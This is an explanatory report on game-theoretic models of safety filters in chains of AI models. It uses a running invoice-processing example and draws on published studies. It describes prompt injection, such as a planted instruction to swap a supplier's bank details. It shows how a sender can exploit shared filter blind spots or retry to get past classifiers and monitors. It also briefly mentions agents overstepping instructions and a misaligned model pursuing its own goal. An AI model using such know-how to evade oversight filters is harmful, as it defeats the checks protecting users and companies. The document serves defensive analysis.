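# Game-Theoretic Models of Safety in Pipelines of AI Components

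## What is a pipeline of AI components, and why treat its safety as a game?

A pipeline of AI components is a chain of models, filters and software tools in which each component, or stage, passes its output to the next as input. Some components do the work a user wants, such as reading, summarising or placing an order. Others are filters, which either pass an item on or block it. Engineers also use the term "compound AI systems". Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) describe a typical one in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on such systems. The system prepares the user's query, retrieves facts, drafts a response, and runs compliance and fact checks before the user gets an answer.

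The boundaries between components depend on who is looking. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, give the example of a content-moderation service, which an outside auditor may treat as a single component, while someone with internal access finds a model, several filters and a review queue. They add that each party in such a chain can generally see and control only the part it manages.

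Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It applies to pipelines because people choose what to send into them, and because the people who build one stage tune it with the other stages in mind. There is no standard game-theoretic model of pipeline safety. The usable theory comes from four older fields: distributed detection (how to combine several noisy sensors' outputs into one decision), signalling and persuasion (what an informed party reveals to an uninformed one), team games (players with the same goal but different information) and security games (a defender sets up protection and an attacker studies it).

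### One item's path through a pipeline

Suppose a company uses AI to handle email from its suppliers. When an invoice arrives, an input filter checks the email's text. A reading model then condenses it to a few lines giving the supplier, amount, due date and any special requests. A second filter checks this summary before it goes to an acting model, which looks up the order, schedules the payment and writes a reply.

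The sender is whoever wrote the email. Most senders just want to be paid, but a few plant an instruction in the invoice, such as one to replace the supplier's bank details, hoping that one of the models will follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

No stage has the whole picture. ("Sees" here means "receives as input".)

| Stage | Sees | Does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The full email | What later stages will make of it |
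| Reading model | The full email and its own instructions | How close the input filter came to blocking the email |
| Handoff filter | The summary | The email |
| Acting model | The summary, its tools and their results | The email, and either filter's score |

The summary is a signal, meaning a noisy observation that correlates with the truth about the email. If the reading model restates the planted instruction as "supplier has new bank details", the handoff filter gets a sentence that also appears in summaries of honest suppliers' emails.

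Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs such a pipeline in its "auto mode". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers. A probe scans files, web pages and command output before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if the content looks like an injection. A classifier then checks each potentially risky action before it runs. The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose because it could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes tool results because hostile text enters through them. The drawback is that if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up.

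Handoffs make the partial view worse. When the main agent delegates work to a subagent, the main agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so every task looks authorised inside the subagent. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier at delegation and again when the results come back. Developers who build their own chains do not get this automatically. According to *Guardrails and human review*, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents runs input filters only for the first agent in the chain, output filters only for the agent that produces the final output, and tool filters only on the tools they are attached to. In the invoice pipeline, a developer would have to add a filter at the handoff.

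### How common such pipelines are

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use. Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the sequence of steps in advance, and some pipelines had more than 20 subtasks. One team's agent prepares insurance approvals by looking up coverage, reviewing medical necessity and checking risk, always in that order. In the survey, 59% of systems combined several models, though only 22 respondents answered that question. For *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (2026), Su, Esposito and colleagues reviewed 138 conference talks by practitioners and found that teams there also split tasks among specialised agents, use predefined workflows and add policy safeguards.

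Both samples over-represent teams willing to talk about their work, so they are better evidence of how companies build these systems than of how many exist. For a sense of scale, McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue are scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

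Not every chain of models includes filters. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed put correctness ahead of security, and often handled security by limiting what the agent could access. But filtered pipelines have now reached ordinary users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change for new sessions on individual and team plans from August 14, and an October update extended it to most Claude apps.

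### The running example, and what "safe" means

A filter's miss rate is the share of harmful items it fails to flag, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Lowering the flagging threshold generally reduces the miss rate and raises the false-alarm rate.

All the calculations that follow use the same numbers. One item in a hundred is harmful. Each of the two filters flags 90% of harmful items and 5% of harmless ones, so its miss rate is 10% and its false-alarm rate is 5%. Letting a harmful item through counts as a loss of 20, and blocking a harmless one counts as a loss of 1.

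These are round numbers, but real filters perform similarly. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested two openly available filters, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, on medical questions. Both blocked over 98% of the harmful ones, with false-alarm rates of 6.4% and 1.3%. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, auto mode blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands. The cost ratio of 20 to 1 is an assumption, and a pipeline that moves money would justify a much higher one.

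If $p$ is the share of harmful items, $m$ the pipeline's miss rate and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the expected cost per item is

$$20\,p\,m + (1-p)\,f.$$

For one filter, that is 20 × 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0695, or 695 per 10,000 items. With two filters, the result depends on how the pipeline combines their flags. The table assumes that the filters err independently, so a miss by one doesn't make the other more likely to miss.

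| Per 10,000 items | Harmful items that get through | Harmless items blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 0 | 2,000 |
| One filter | 10 | 495 | 695 |
| Two filters, block if either flags | 1 | 965 | 985 |
| Two filters, block only if both flag | 19 | 25 | 405 |

The safest rule depends on the definition of "safe", and this report uses two. The first is a low expected cost. By this definition the last rule is best, even though it lets through nearly twice as many harmful items as a single filter. The second is a low chance that harm reaches the end, with an acceptable rate of wrongful blocking. By this definition the either-flag rule is best if blocking almost one harmless item in ten is acceptable. If at most 5% of harmless items may be blocked, the single filter is best.

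The second definition also keeps comparisons fair, since any filter can catch more harmful content by blocking more overall. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) studies a filter called Jev and compares a plain input filter with a tiered design that also reviews some outputs. When the two designs were matched on how often they refused harmless requests, the extra review added little on one set of prompts and gave no consistent gain on another.

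### Faults and adversaries

The table multiplies failure probabilities, as engineers do when they calculate the reliability of pumps and power lines. That is enough for accidental faults. If an honest supplier's software garbles an invoice, the error does not depend on where the filters are weak. Two independent filters will both miss it one time in a hundred, and that rate will not change from month to month.

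Pan and colleagues use the standard engineering definition of reliability, which is how likely a system is to run without failing over a given time and in a given environment. An adversary can change the environment. Suppose the first filter misses exactly those planted instructions that are in a rare language, and the second misses exactly those that survive in the summary as a routine accounting step. Each feature occurs in 10% of harmful items, independently of the other, so 1% of harmful items have both features and pass both filters, as in the table. A sender who finds this out can give every harmful item both features, and all of them will pass even though neither filter has changed. The 100 harmful items then add 2,000 to the total, and the 965 harmless items that the filters still block add 965. The total of 2,965 is worse than having no filters at all.

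This case is extreme, but any filter's miss rate depends on the mix of items it receives. In the Jev study, the filter gave much higher harmfulness scores to the prompts in AdvBench, a standard test set, than to the unsafe prompts in another, XSTest, so a threshold that works very well on AdvBench may miss many of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. In its first published tests of auto mode, Anthropic measured a miss rate of 5.7% on synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions (the second figure is rough because the sample is small). A sender that can choose what to send will look for the kind of item the filter misses more often.

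Even when the filters' errors are random, a sender can get through by trying repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of passing both filters, 69 attempts give the sender a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Limiting retries reduces this risk. Auto mode, for example, stops and calls in a human after three consecutive blocked actions, or 20 in a session.

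Security analysts reached the same view about physical infrastructure two decades ago. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006) argue in *Defending Critical Infrastructure* that an intelligent attacker will deliberately cause the events that would bring a system down. Fault-tree analysis doesn't account for this, because it rates a system as robust if the small sets of events that would make it fail are improbable. They instead model the defender and attacker as optimising in turn. For example, suppose a city can guard only some of its subway stations, and attackers see which ones are guarded and strike the most valuable of the rest. The city should choose the guard plan whose worst possible strike does the least damage. For a pipeline, this means judging filters against the most damaging input a sender could find, instead of average traffic.

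Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything it needs to know. They defend this assumption as prudent because the defender does no worse than predicted if the attacker knows less. That is true of the damage from attacks, but cautious filters also block harmless items every day. A company that tunes its filters against an all-knowing sender may block many harmless items to stop attacks that nobody attempts.

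### Players, strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

A game has players, who make choices. A strategy is a player's full plan of action, and a payoff is a number measuring how good an outcome is for that player. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sorts research on groups of language models by these three elements and a fourth, information, which is what each player knows when it chooses. In the running example, the sender gains when a harmful item reaches the end of the pipeline, and the company's payoff is minus the expected cost.

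A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own. Suppose a sender can hide an instruction in either an email's text or an attached image, and the company can thoroughly check only one of them. The check catches 90% of the instructions hidden where the company looks, and those hidden in the other place all get through. If the company always checks the text, the sender will always use the image, and vice versa, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. In equilibrium, both sides use a mixed strategy, which means they choose at random, in this case with even odds. The company then catches 45% of the instructions, and neither side can do better by changing its odds.

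Equilibrium reasoning is also needed when nobody is hostile, because components, including human reviewers, respond to one another. In the study behind Anthropic's decision on auto mode, paid testers reviewed a long series of permission prompts, one of which the researchers had replaced with a dangerous command. The testers blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so their miss rate depended on what the previous stage had been sending them.

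Owners of components respond too. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, models two parties who put effort $x_1$ and $x_2$ into a system that works with probability $P(x_1+x_2)$. Each party $i$ values a working system at $v_i$ and pays $c_i$ per unit of effort. Party 1 wants total effort to reach some level $\bar{x}_1$, beyond which another unit would cost it more than it gains. Its best reply is therefore to supply $\bar{x}_1 - x_2$, or nothing if the other party already supplies that much. In equilibrium, the party with the higher ratio of value to cost supplies all the effort. Similarly, if two teams each run one filter and the input filter improves, the team behind the handoff filter has a reason to relax its threshold so that it annoys fewer customers. A calculation that holds the second filter at 90% would then overstate the gain. The offset would usually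 be partial, because real filters, unlike the efforts in Varian's model, are not perfect substitutes.

Anyone who builds a game-theoretic model of a pipeline has to decide which components are players. A player does not need a mind, so a filter can count as one if its owner or a training process sets its behaviour to increase some payoff. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and they need to be modelled differently. Honest mistakes and overeager behaviour are faults, which can be represented as chance events with fixed probabilities. Prompt injection adds an outside player, the sender of the injected instructions. The fourth reason is a misaligned AI model that pursues its own goal, which Anthropic says it does not currently see in practice. In that case the component itself is a player, with a payoff that differs from its owner's.

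## How is a pipeline written as a game with imperfect information?

An extensive-form game is a tree of successive moves with payoffs at the ends. It has imperfect information if a player sometimes has to move without knowing everything that has happened. Poker has imperfect information because some cards are hidden. A pipeline does too, because the handoff filter in the invoice example has to act without seeing the email.

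### The parts of the definition

*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) represents a game as $(N, T, P, D, \lambda, I, U)$. Each part has a counterpart in the pipeline.

- The players, $N$, are whoever makes choices. Here they are the sender and the two filters.
- The tree, $T$, has one point for every history, meaning a full record of the moves so far. "The sender sent a harmful email and the input filter passed it" is part of such a record.
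- The actions, $D$, are a player's options at each point, such as passing or blocking. The labels, $\lambda$, match each action to a branch of the tree.
- The probabilities, $P$, belong to chance moves, where the tree branches at random. Chance covers anything that nobody chooses, such as a filter's measurement error.
- The information sets, $I$, group together the points that the player who moves there cannot tell apart.
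- The payoffs, $U$, give every player a number at each end point.

All the points in an information set must belong to the same player and offer the same options. If the options differed, the player could use them to tell the points apart.

A player may be unable to see a move that has already happened. Fourny (2019), in *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime*, compares this to people deciding in separate rooms with no communication. Filters that run in parallel can be modeled the same way. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025) represents two simultaneous moves as successive ones and puts the second player's decision points in a single information set, because that player cannot see the first move.

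*Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) distinguishes imperfect information, which is uncertainty about the history of the game, from incomplete information, which is uncertainty about its structure, such as another player's aims. A filter faces both, since the sender may or may not be honest. The usual solution is to start the game tree with a chance move that makes the sender honest or hostile, which turns uncertainty about the sender's aims into uncertainty about an earlier move.

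### Building the tree for the invoice pipeline

To keep the game tree small, suppose each filter gets one of two signals, "alarm" or "quiet", and then passes or blocks the item. The reading model appears only as a source of noise in the handoff filter's signal. The acting model carries out whatever reaches it, so it needs no move.

| Step | Who moves | Branches | Points at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
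| 1 | Sender | Harmful or harmless | 1 |
| 2 | Chance | Input filter's signal: alarm with probability 90% if the item is harmful, 5% if harmless | 2 |
| 3 | Input filter | Pass or block | 4 |
| 4 | Chance | Handoff filter's signal, with the same probabilities | 4 |
| 5 | Handoff filter | Pass or block | 8 |

A block at step 3 ends the game, so step 4 has four points instead of eight. Counting those early endings, the tree has 20 end points. Both filters have the same payoff as the company, which is −20 if a harmful item gets through, −1 if a filter blocks a harmless one, and 0 otherwise. The sender's payoff is zero if a filter blocks the item and positive if the item gets through, with a larger payoff for a harmful item.

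On one path through the tree, the sender plants an instruction, the input filter gets a quiet signal and passes the email, and the handoff filter also gets a quiet signal and passes the summary. If the sender's behaviour is fixed at one harmful item in a hundred, step 1 becomes another chance move, and this path has probability 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.10, or one in 10,000. This path corresponds to the one harmful item in the earlier table that got past both filters under the either-flag rule.

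The input filter has two information sets, one for each signal. The set after an alarm contains two points, one where the item is harmful and one where it is harmless and the alarm is false. The handoff filter also has two information sets, but each contains four points. When its signal is quiet, the item may be harmful or harmless, and in either case the input filter may have passed it after a quiet signal or despite an alarm. The handoff filter observes only its own signal and the item's arrival.

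Now suppose the company wants to give the handoff filter some information about the input filter's signal. If it forwards the exact signal, each set of four points splits into two sets of two. The reading model's summary might instead include a note that the email looked suspicious. Say the note appears in 80% of summaries after an alarm and, by mistake, in 10% after a quiet signal. The game then needs another chance move after the input filter passes the item, with the branches "note" and "no note". The handoff filter now has four information sets, one for each combination of the note's presence or absence and its own signal. Each still contains four points, because a note can appear or be missing after either signal from the input filter.

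Any noisy view of another component can be written as a chance move followed by an information set. The chance move's probabilities depend on what the other component received or did, and the information set contains every history that could have produced the same observation.

Chance moves can also represent shared blind spots. The table gives the handoff filter a 90% chance of an alarm on any harmful item, but the probabilities can differ across the four chance points. If instructions that the input filter misses are also hard to spot in a summary, the chance of an alarm on that branch might be only 50%.

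The information sets determine which policies are possible. In the earlier table, the rule with the lowest cost was to block only if both filters flag, at 405 per 10,000 items. That rule is not possible in this tree, because the input filter would have to pass the items it flags, and the handoff filter would need the input filter's signal to identify them. As long as the signals stay private and the sender's behaviour is fixed, the filters do best when one follows its signal and the other passes everything, at a cost of 695.

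### Strategies and beliefs

A behaviour strategy gives the probability of each action at each of a player's information sets. For the handoff filter, it consists of the probability of blocking after an alarm and the probability of blocking after a quiet signal. It cannot include a separate probability for "quiet, but the input filter had an alarm", because the filter cannot act on that difference. Together with the chance probabilities, the players' strategies $\sigma$ give every history $h$ a probability $P^\sigma(h)$, the product of the probabilities along its path. A player's expected payoff is the average of their payoffs at the end points, weighted by these probabilities.

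A model can also treat the company as a single player that moves at both filters. The company then has imperfect recall, because it no longer has the input filter's signal when it moves at the handoff filter. This affects how it can randomise. If the company flips one coin each morning to set both filters, it can make them strict on the same days, which it could not do with a separate coin for each filter. For the same reason, *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen et al., 2026), which studies attacks spread over many messages, lets its defender randomise over complete plans. Imperfect recall is more extreme when a pipeline calls the same memoryless filter twice on identical text. Both calls are then in the same information set, so the filter's decision cannot depend on whether it has already made one.

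A belief is the probability a player gives to each point in an information set. For a filter, it is a number that the designers could calculate. If the strategies lead to an information set $I$ with positive probability, Bayes' rule fixes the belief at each of its points:

$$\mu(h) = \frac{P^\sigma(h)}{\sum_{h' \in I} P^\sigma(h')}.$$

This is the share of visits to the set that come through $h$. For the handoff filter, the shares depend on how often the sender sends harmful items and on what the input filter lets through.

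A perfect Bayesian equilibrium combines strategies with beliefs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) defines it through requirements that also apply to the filters. A player must have a belief at every information set where it might move. Its action there must maximize its expected payoff, given that belief and the other players' strategies. At every information set that the strategies make reachable, the belief must follow from Bayes' rule.

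### Why Nash equilibrium is not enough

Nash equilibrium requires only that no player could gain by changing its own strategy. It is a weak test for stages that play never reaches, because a player's plan for those stages doesn't affect its payoff.

Suppose the handoff filter has a third option, which is to halt all supplier payments at a loss of 50, and one in a hundred items is still harmful. The handoff filter halts payments if anything reaches it, and the input filter blocks every email. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though both filters have the same goal, because neither can do better by changing its plan alone. If the input filter passed an email, it would trigger the loss of 50. If the handoff filter changed its plan, nothing would happen, because no email reaches it. The total loss is 9,900 per 10,000 items, compared with 695 for a single filter.

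Game theorists call a plan like the handoff filter's a non-credible threat. Subgame perfection is the standard way to rule out such threats. It requires an equilibrium in every part of the tree that forms a game of its own. But as Vonk and colleagues explain, such a part must contain each information set either completely or not at all. In the invoice tree, the filters' information sets span the harmful and harmless branches, so no smaller part qualifies, and subgame perfection requires nothing beyond an equilibrium in the whole tree.

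Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules out the halt. If an item did arrive, blocking it would lose at most 1, so halting is a bad choice whatever the handoff filter believes. However, the company could still end up blocking every invoice. If the input filter blocks everything, Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the handoff filter should believe about an item that arrives, because the formula would divide by zero. The handoff filter could then believe that any such item is harmful and block it, which would give the input filter no reason to pass anything.

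A stricter concept, trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, closes this gap. Hammond and colleagues describe it as requiring each player's strategy to remain a best response when the others make small mistakes. If the input filter occasionally passes an email by mistake, some items reach the handoff filter and Bayes' rule applies. At a base rate of one in a hundred, an item with a quiet signal is then so likely to be harmless that passing it has a lower expected loss than blocking it, even if the input filter makes mistakes only after alarms. Once the handoff filter passes items with quiet signals, the input filter does better by letting emails through.

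A stage that receives no harmful inputs today may receive many after someone retunes the filter before it. An ordinary Nash equilibrium does not determine how the stage would behave then.

### The same pipeline as an influence diagram

The tree grows quickly because it has a separate point for every history. A multi-agent influence diagram, which Koller and Milch introduced, has one node per variable instead, so the invoice pipeline takes seven nodes. An arrow into a chance or payoff node means that the node depends on the variable the arrow comes from, and an arrow into a decision node means that the player knows that variable's value when it decides.

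| Node | Kind | Arrows from |
|---|---|---|
| Item: harmful or harmless | Decision (sender) | None |
| Input filter's signal | Chance | Item |
| Input filter's choice | Decision | Input filter's signal |
| Handoff filter's signal | Chance | Item |
| Handoff filter's choice | Decision | Handoff filter's signal; input filter's choice |
| Sender's payoff | Payoff | Item; both filters' choices |
| Company's payoff | Payoff | Item; both filters' choices |

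The missing arrows show what each component cannot observe. No arrow runs from the item to either filter's choice, because neither filter observes the truth about the item directly. There is also no arrow from the input filter's signal to the handoff filter's choice. Showing this in the tree requires grouping eight points correctly. An engineer can use one row of the table to find what the handoff filter does not observe.

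The diagram's size advantage over the tree grows with the length of the chain. With two filters, the tree has 39 points, including the ends. With ten filters of the same kind, the tree has 12,279 points and the diagram has 23 nodes. The probability and payoff tables behind the nodes can still get long, though, and trees are sometimes better at showing asymmetric problems such as a pipeline, where a block ends the game early. In the diagram, the handoff filter still decides on items that the input filter has already blocked, so the modeler has to make the payoffs for those items independent of that decision.

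The diagram also helps show which decisions depend on which others. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with two taxis choosing between an expensive hotel and a cheap one next door. The first taxi needs to know the second's policy because it has to guess where the second will go, but the second can see where the first has parked and so doesn't need to know the first's policy. A test based only on the arrows detects such dependencies by checking whether a change in the rule at one decision could still affect what a player should do at another, given everything that player already observes.

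In the invoice pipeline, each filter's best rule depends on the other's. The input filter's best rule depends on what the handoff filter will catch. The handoff filter's best rule depends on how strict the input filter is, because an item that passed a strict filter is less suspicious than one that passed a lax filter. The two rules therefore have to be worked out together. Adding an arrow from the input filter's signal to the handoff filter's choice removes the second dependence, because the handoff filter then has the evidence itself. If the sender's behaviour is fixed, the company can then settle the handoff filter's rule first and choose the input filter's rule to suit it.

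If different teams in a company own the filters and share signals, the handoff team does not have to recalculate its threshold every time the input team changes its own. A strategic sender makes the thresholds partly dependent on each other again, because the sender's best choice depends on both filters and the filters' best thresholds depend on the sender.

Hammond and colleagues prove that converting between a diagram and its matching tree preserves Nash equilibria in both directions. A longer treatment, *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023), shows that the diagram often contains more separately solvable parts than the tree, so subgame perfection can rule out more non-credible threats in the diagram.

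### What published AI models assume about information

Researchers have written several AI safety problems as games, but they make different assumptions about what the defending side can see. In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) defined the Red Team Game, which they believed was the first game-theoretic treatment of red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. A red model and a blue model take turns writing sentences. The red model tries to draw out toxic replies, and what one side gains the other loses. Each model's strategy depends on the dialogue so far, and the definition has no chance moves or information sets. This suits a test in which everyone knows that the red model is hostile, but it leaves out the filter's main difficulty, which is that most senders are honest.

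Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, explicitly assume perfect information. They use a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a move and the other responds after seeing it. In each round, the defender commits to accepting, rejecting or redirecting a prompt, and the attacker then writes the next one. The game tree shows a danger that single-prompt tests miss, which is that a polite redirection avoids harm now but may help the attacker write a follow-up that succeeds.

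Perfect information reasonably describes a chat transcript, which both sides can read, but not the invoice pipeline, where the same sentence about new bank details may come from an honest supplier or a thief. It also leaves no role for random checks. As Schmid (2021) points out in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, a perfect-information game always has an optimal strategy without randomness, while in games with hidden information optimal play often requires it, as in the choice between checking an email's text and its image. The payoffs in Han and Zhu's game are also a problem. The defender loses 1 if the attack succeeds and nothing otherwise, so rejecting every prompt is a perfect defence.

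The *Safety Game* of Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026) does include hidden intent. A chance move at the start decides whether a reply will count for its helpfulness or for its risk, and the model has to choose without seeing the result. It picks from a list of candidate replies, one of which is a safe refusal. Let $M_i$ be how much more helpful reply $i$ is than the refusal, $\Delta_i$ how much riskier it is, and $\pi_i$ the probability of sending it. The version they deploy maximises

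$$\sum_i \pi_i M_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \pi_i \Delta_i \le T,$$

where $T$ is a risk budget. They treat the scores as noisy sensor readings. If no risk score is off by more than $\varepsilon$, then lowering the budget by $2\varepsilon$ keeps the true risk within the original limit. The factor of two is there because the reply's score and the refusal's score may both be wrong.

On 440 unsafe instructions, with risk scores from the filter Llama Guard, this method selected a safe response 419 times, and the best fixed threshold did so 338 times. But the method keeps extra risk within the budget only on average. If a reply's extra risk is 0.4 and the budget is 0.2, the model may send that reply half the time and refuse the other half. *MAGIC* (2026), which trains an attacker and a defender against each other, objects to guarantees in expectation because good responses can offset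 a harmful one in the average. For a pipeline, the larger gap is that the Safety Game has only one round. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh list sequential dependencies among its limitations, and in a pipeline each step depends on earlier ones.

Signalling games include a handoff. In the version that Benavoli and colleagues use, chance draws a type, which only the sender observes. The sender transmits a message, and the receiver acts on it without seeing the type. They add a further step in which the sender may move again if the receiver hands the decision back. In their application, the sender is a human whose type is their preferences, and the receiver is a robot that can act, do nothing or defer to the human, who may then switch it off. This is close to an acting model that can refer a payment to a person, but it covers only one link, and the robot and the human have the same goal. The human's choices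 are noisy, but the message is transmitted without error. A follow-up by the same three researchers, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), also has one informed player and one uninformed player.

The October 2026 game by La Malfa and colleagues is the closest model to a full pipeline. Only the attacker knows the true objective of a conversation. An observation map specifies which part of the history the defender receives at each turn, and histories that give the same observation form an information set. A stateless defender receives only the current prompt, while a defender with perfect recall receives the whole history.

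They prove that a stateless defender cannot always be both safe and useful. Suppose answering a certain prompt is helpful in one conversation and completes an attack in another. The stateless defender gets the same input both times, so it must answer with the same probability. If that probability is above zero, the attack sometimes works, and if it is zero, the honest user gets no help. The handoff filter has this problem whenever "supplier has new bank details" arrives in a summary. Letting the defender see a fixed number of recent prompts doesn't solve the problem in general, because the detail that distinguishes the two conversations may lie further back.

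The remedy is a "watchman", a running record that the system updates at every turn and gives to the defender. In a pipeline, this might be a label that stays with the item and records that the bank details came from the body of an email. However, the number of states an exact watchman needs may grow exponentially. The game is also a limited model of a pipeline because one defender, rather than a chain of components, answers every prompt, and its observations contain no random noise.

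| Game | Rounds | Hidden from the defender or receiver | Noise | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Several | Nothing | None | None |
| Han and Zhu | Several | Nothing | None | None |
| Nguyen and Tran-Thanh | One | User's intent | In the scores | Lost helpfulness |
| Benavoli and colleagues | One message and a possible reply | Human's preferences | In the human's choices | Lost benefit of acting |
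| La Malfa and colleagues | Several | User's objective and, in some versions, past turns | None | Lost helpfulness |

All five have a single defender or receiver, so none of them can represent two filters with different information about the same item, or show whether the second filter would catch what the first one missed. The two-player view is still useful for training. According to La Malfa and colleagues, OpenAI has reported training a model called GPT-Red through attacker–defender self-play and using it to harden GPT-5.6.

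Other work supplies some of the missing parts. In *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025), one language model acts on another's message and its own private context, with spearphishing as an application. *DarkForest* (2026) treats several models' answers as private signals about a hidden truth, and allows that they may agree only because they share an error. *$S^3$* (2026) covers an AI agent's whole workflow, from input and memory to tool results, with defences at each stage, but it is an engineering framework with no players or payoffs. No published game appears to combine a strategic sender, a chain of filters with different information, noisy handoffs and a penalty for false alarms. The invoice tree can include all four only because it is small enough to draw by hand.

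## What can a filter infer from a noisy signal about an earlier stage?

An item that reaches the handoff filter has already passed the input filter, and that alone makes it less likely to be harmful. In the running example, harm becomes so unlikely that passing the item is the better choice even when the handoff filter raises an alarm.

### The ignored alarm

Suppose one email in a hundred is harmful, and senders don't react to the filters in ways that change this rate. The table shows what happens to 10,000 emails as they pass through two filters that err independently.

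| Evidence so far | Harmful | Harmless | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Alarm at the input filter | 90 | 495 | 15.4% |
| Quiet at the input filter | 10 | 9,405 | 0.1% |
| Quiet at the input filter, then alarm at the handoff filter | 9 | 470 | 1.9% |

Bayes' rule here means dividing the number of harmful emails in a row by the total number of emails in that row. An email that triggers an alarm at the input filter has a 90/585, or 15.4%, chance of being harmful. If the input filter blocks those emails, it passes the other 9,415, of which 10 are harmful. The handoff filter then raises an alarm on 9 of those 10, but also on 5% of the 9,405 harmless ones, so an email that triggers its alarm has only a 9/479, or 1.9%, chance of being harmful.

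If the chance of harm is $q$, passing an item loses $20q$ on average and blocking it loses $1-q$. Blocking is better when $20q > 1-q$, that is, when $q$ is above 1/21, or 4.8%. After an alarm from the input filter, $q$ is above this threshold, but after one from the handoff filter it isn't. Acting on the handoff filter's alarms would stop 9 harmful emails, which reduces the loss by 180, and block 470 harmless ones, which increases it by 470. The net increase of 290 is the difference between the losses for the single filter (695) and the either-flag rule (985) in the first section's table.

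The calculation is shorter in odds. An alarm from either filter multiplies the odds of harm by 0.90/0.05, or 18, and a quiet signal multiplies them by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. These multipliers are called likelihood ratios. Starting from odds of 1 to 99,

$$\frac{1}{99}\times\frac{0.10}{0.95}\times\frac{0.90}{0.05}\approx\frac{1}{52}.$$

Blocking is worthwhile when the odds that an item is harmful exceed 1 to 20, so an alarm from the handoff filter would need a likelihood ratio of at least 47 to justify blocking. A filter that catches 90% of harmful items achieves this ratio only if its false-alarm rate is below about 1.9%.

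A team can easily misconfigure the handoff filter by testing it on raw email. In that test, 15.4% of the filter's alarms are real, so the team will set it to block. That setting makes the pipeline worse when the handoff filter runs behind the input filter.

This result depends on the numbers. The handoff filter should act on its alarms if more than 2.6% of emails are harmful, if a missed harmful email costs more than 52 times as much as a wrongful block, or if the input filter misses more than 26% of harmful emails. It should also act on them if the company cares more about keeping harm out than about total cost and accepts the either-flag rule's wrongful blocks. Correlated misses weaken the case for acting on the alarms. If the handoff filter catches only half of what the input filter missed, its alarm implies only about a 1.1% chance of harm.

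Ignoring the alarms also makes sense only while the input filter works. If the input team switches its filter off without telling anyone, and the handoff filter still ignores its alarms, all 100 harmful emails get through.

The second filter's signal is far more useful on emails the input filter would block. A quiet signal on one of these emails lowers the chance of harm from 15.4% to 1.9%, so the company should release it. This is the both-flag rule (405 in the first section's table), which a pipeline can't use if the input filter's block is final.

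### What later processing can't add

So far the handoff filter's signal has been as good as the input filter's. In a real pipeline it comes from a summary, and a theorem called the data processing inequality limits what a summary can contain. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies it to messages between language models. Let $Y$ be the truth, $C$ the full context and $M$ a message produced from $C$ alone. Then

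$$I(Y;C)\ \ge\ I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the invoice pipeline, $Y$ is whether the email is harmful, $C$ is the email and $M$ is the summary. However good the reading model is, its summary can't contain more evidence about $Y$ than the email does.

The inequality applies at every further step. *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (2026) tests a chain in which one model reports on a text, a second assesses the report, and a third classifies the text from the assessment alone. The third model can use at most the evidence about the text that the first report preserved.

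Even a modest loss of information can make a message useless. The note from the previous section appears in 80% of summaries after an alarm and in 10% after a quiet signal. Suppose the input filter passes everything and leaves the decision to the handoff filter. If the input filter forwarded its exact signal, the cost would be 405. The note appears for 73% of harmful emails and 13.5% of harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio is 5.4, compared with 18 for the exact signal. If the handoff filter's own signal is an alarm, it should put the chance of harm at 50% with the note and 5.4% without it, both above the 4.8% bar. If its own signal is quiet, the chance is below 1% either way. The note contains information, but not enough to change the decision, so the handoff filter should follow its own signal and the cost is back at 695.

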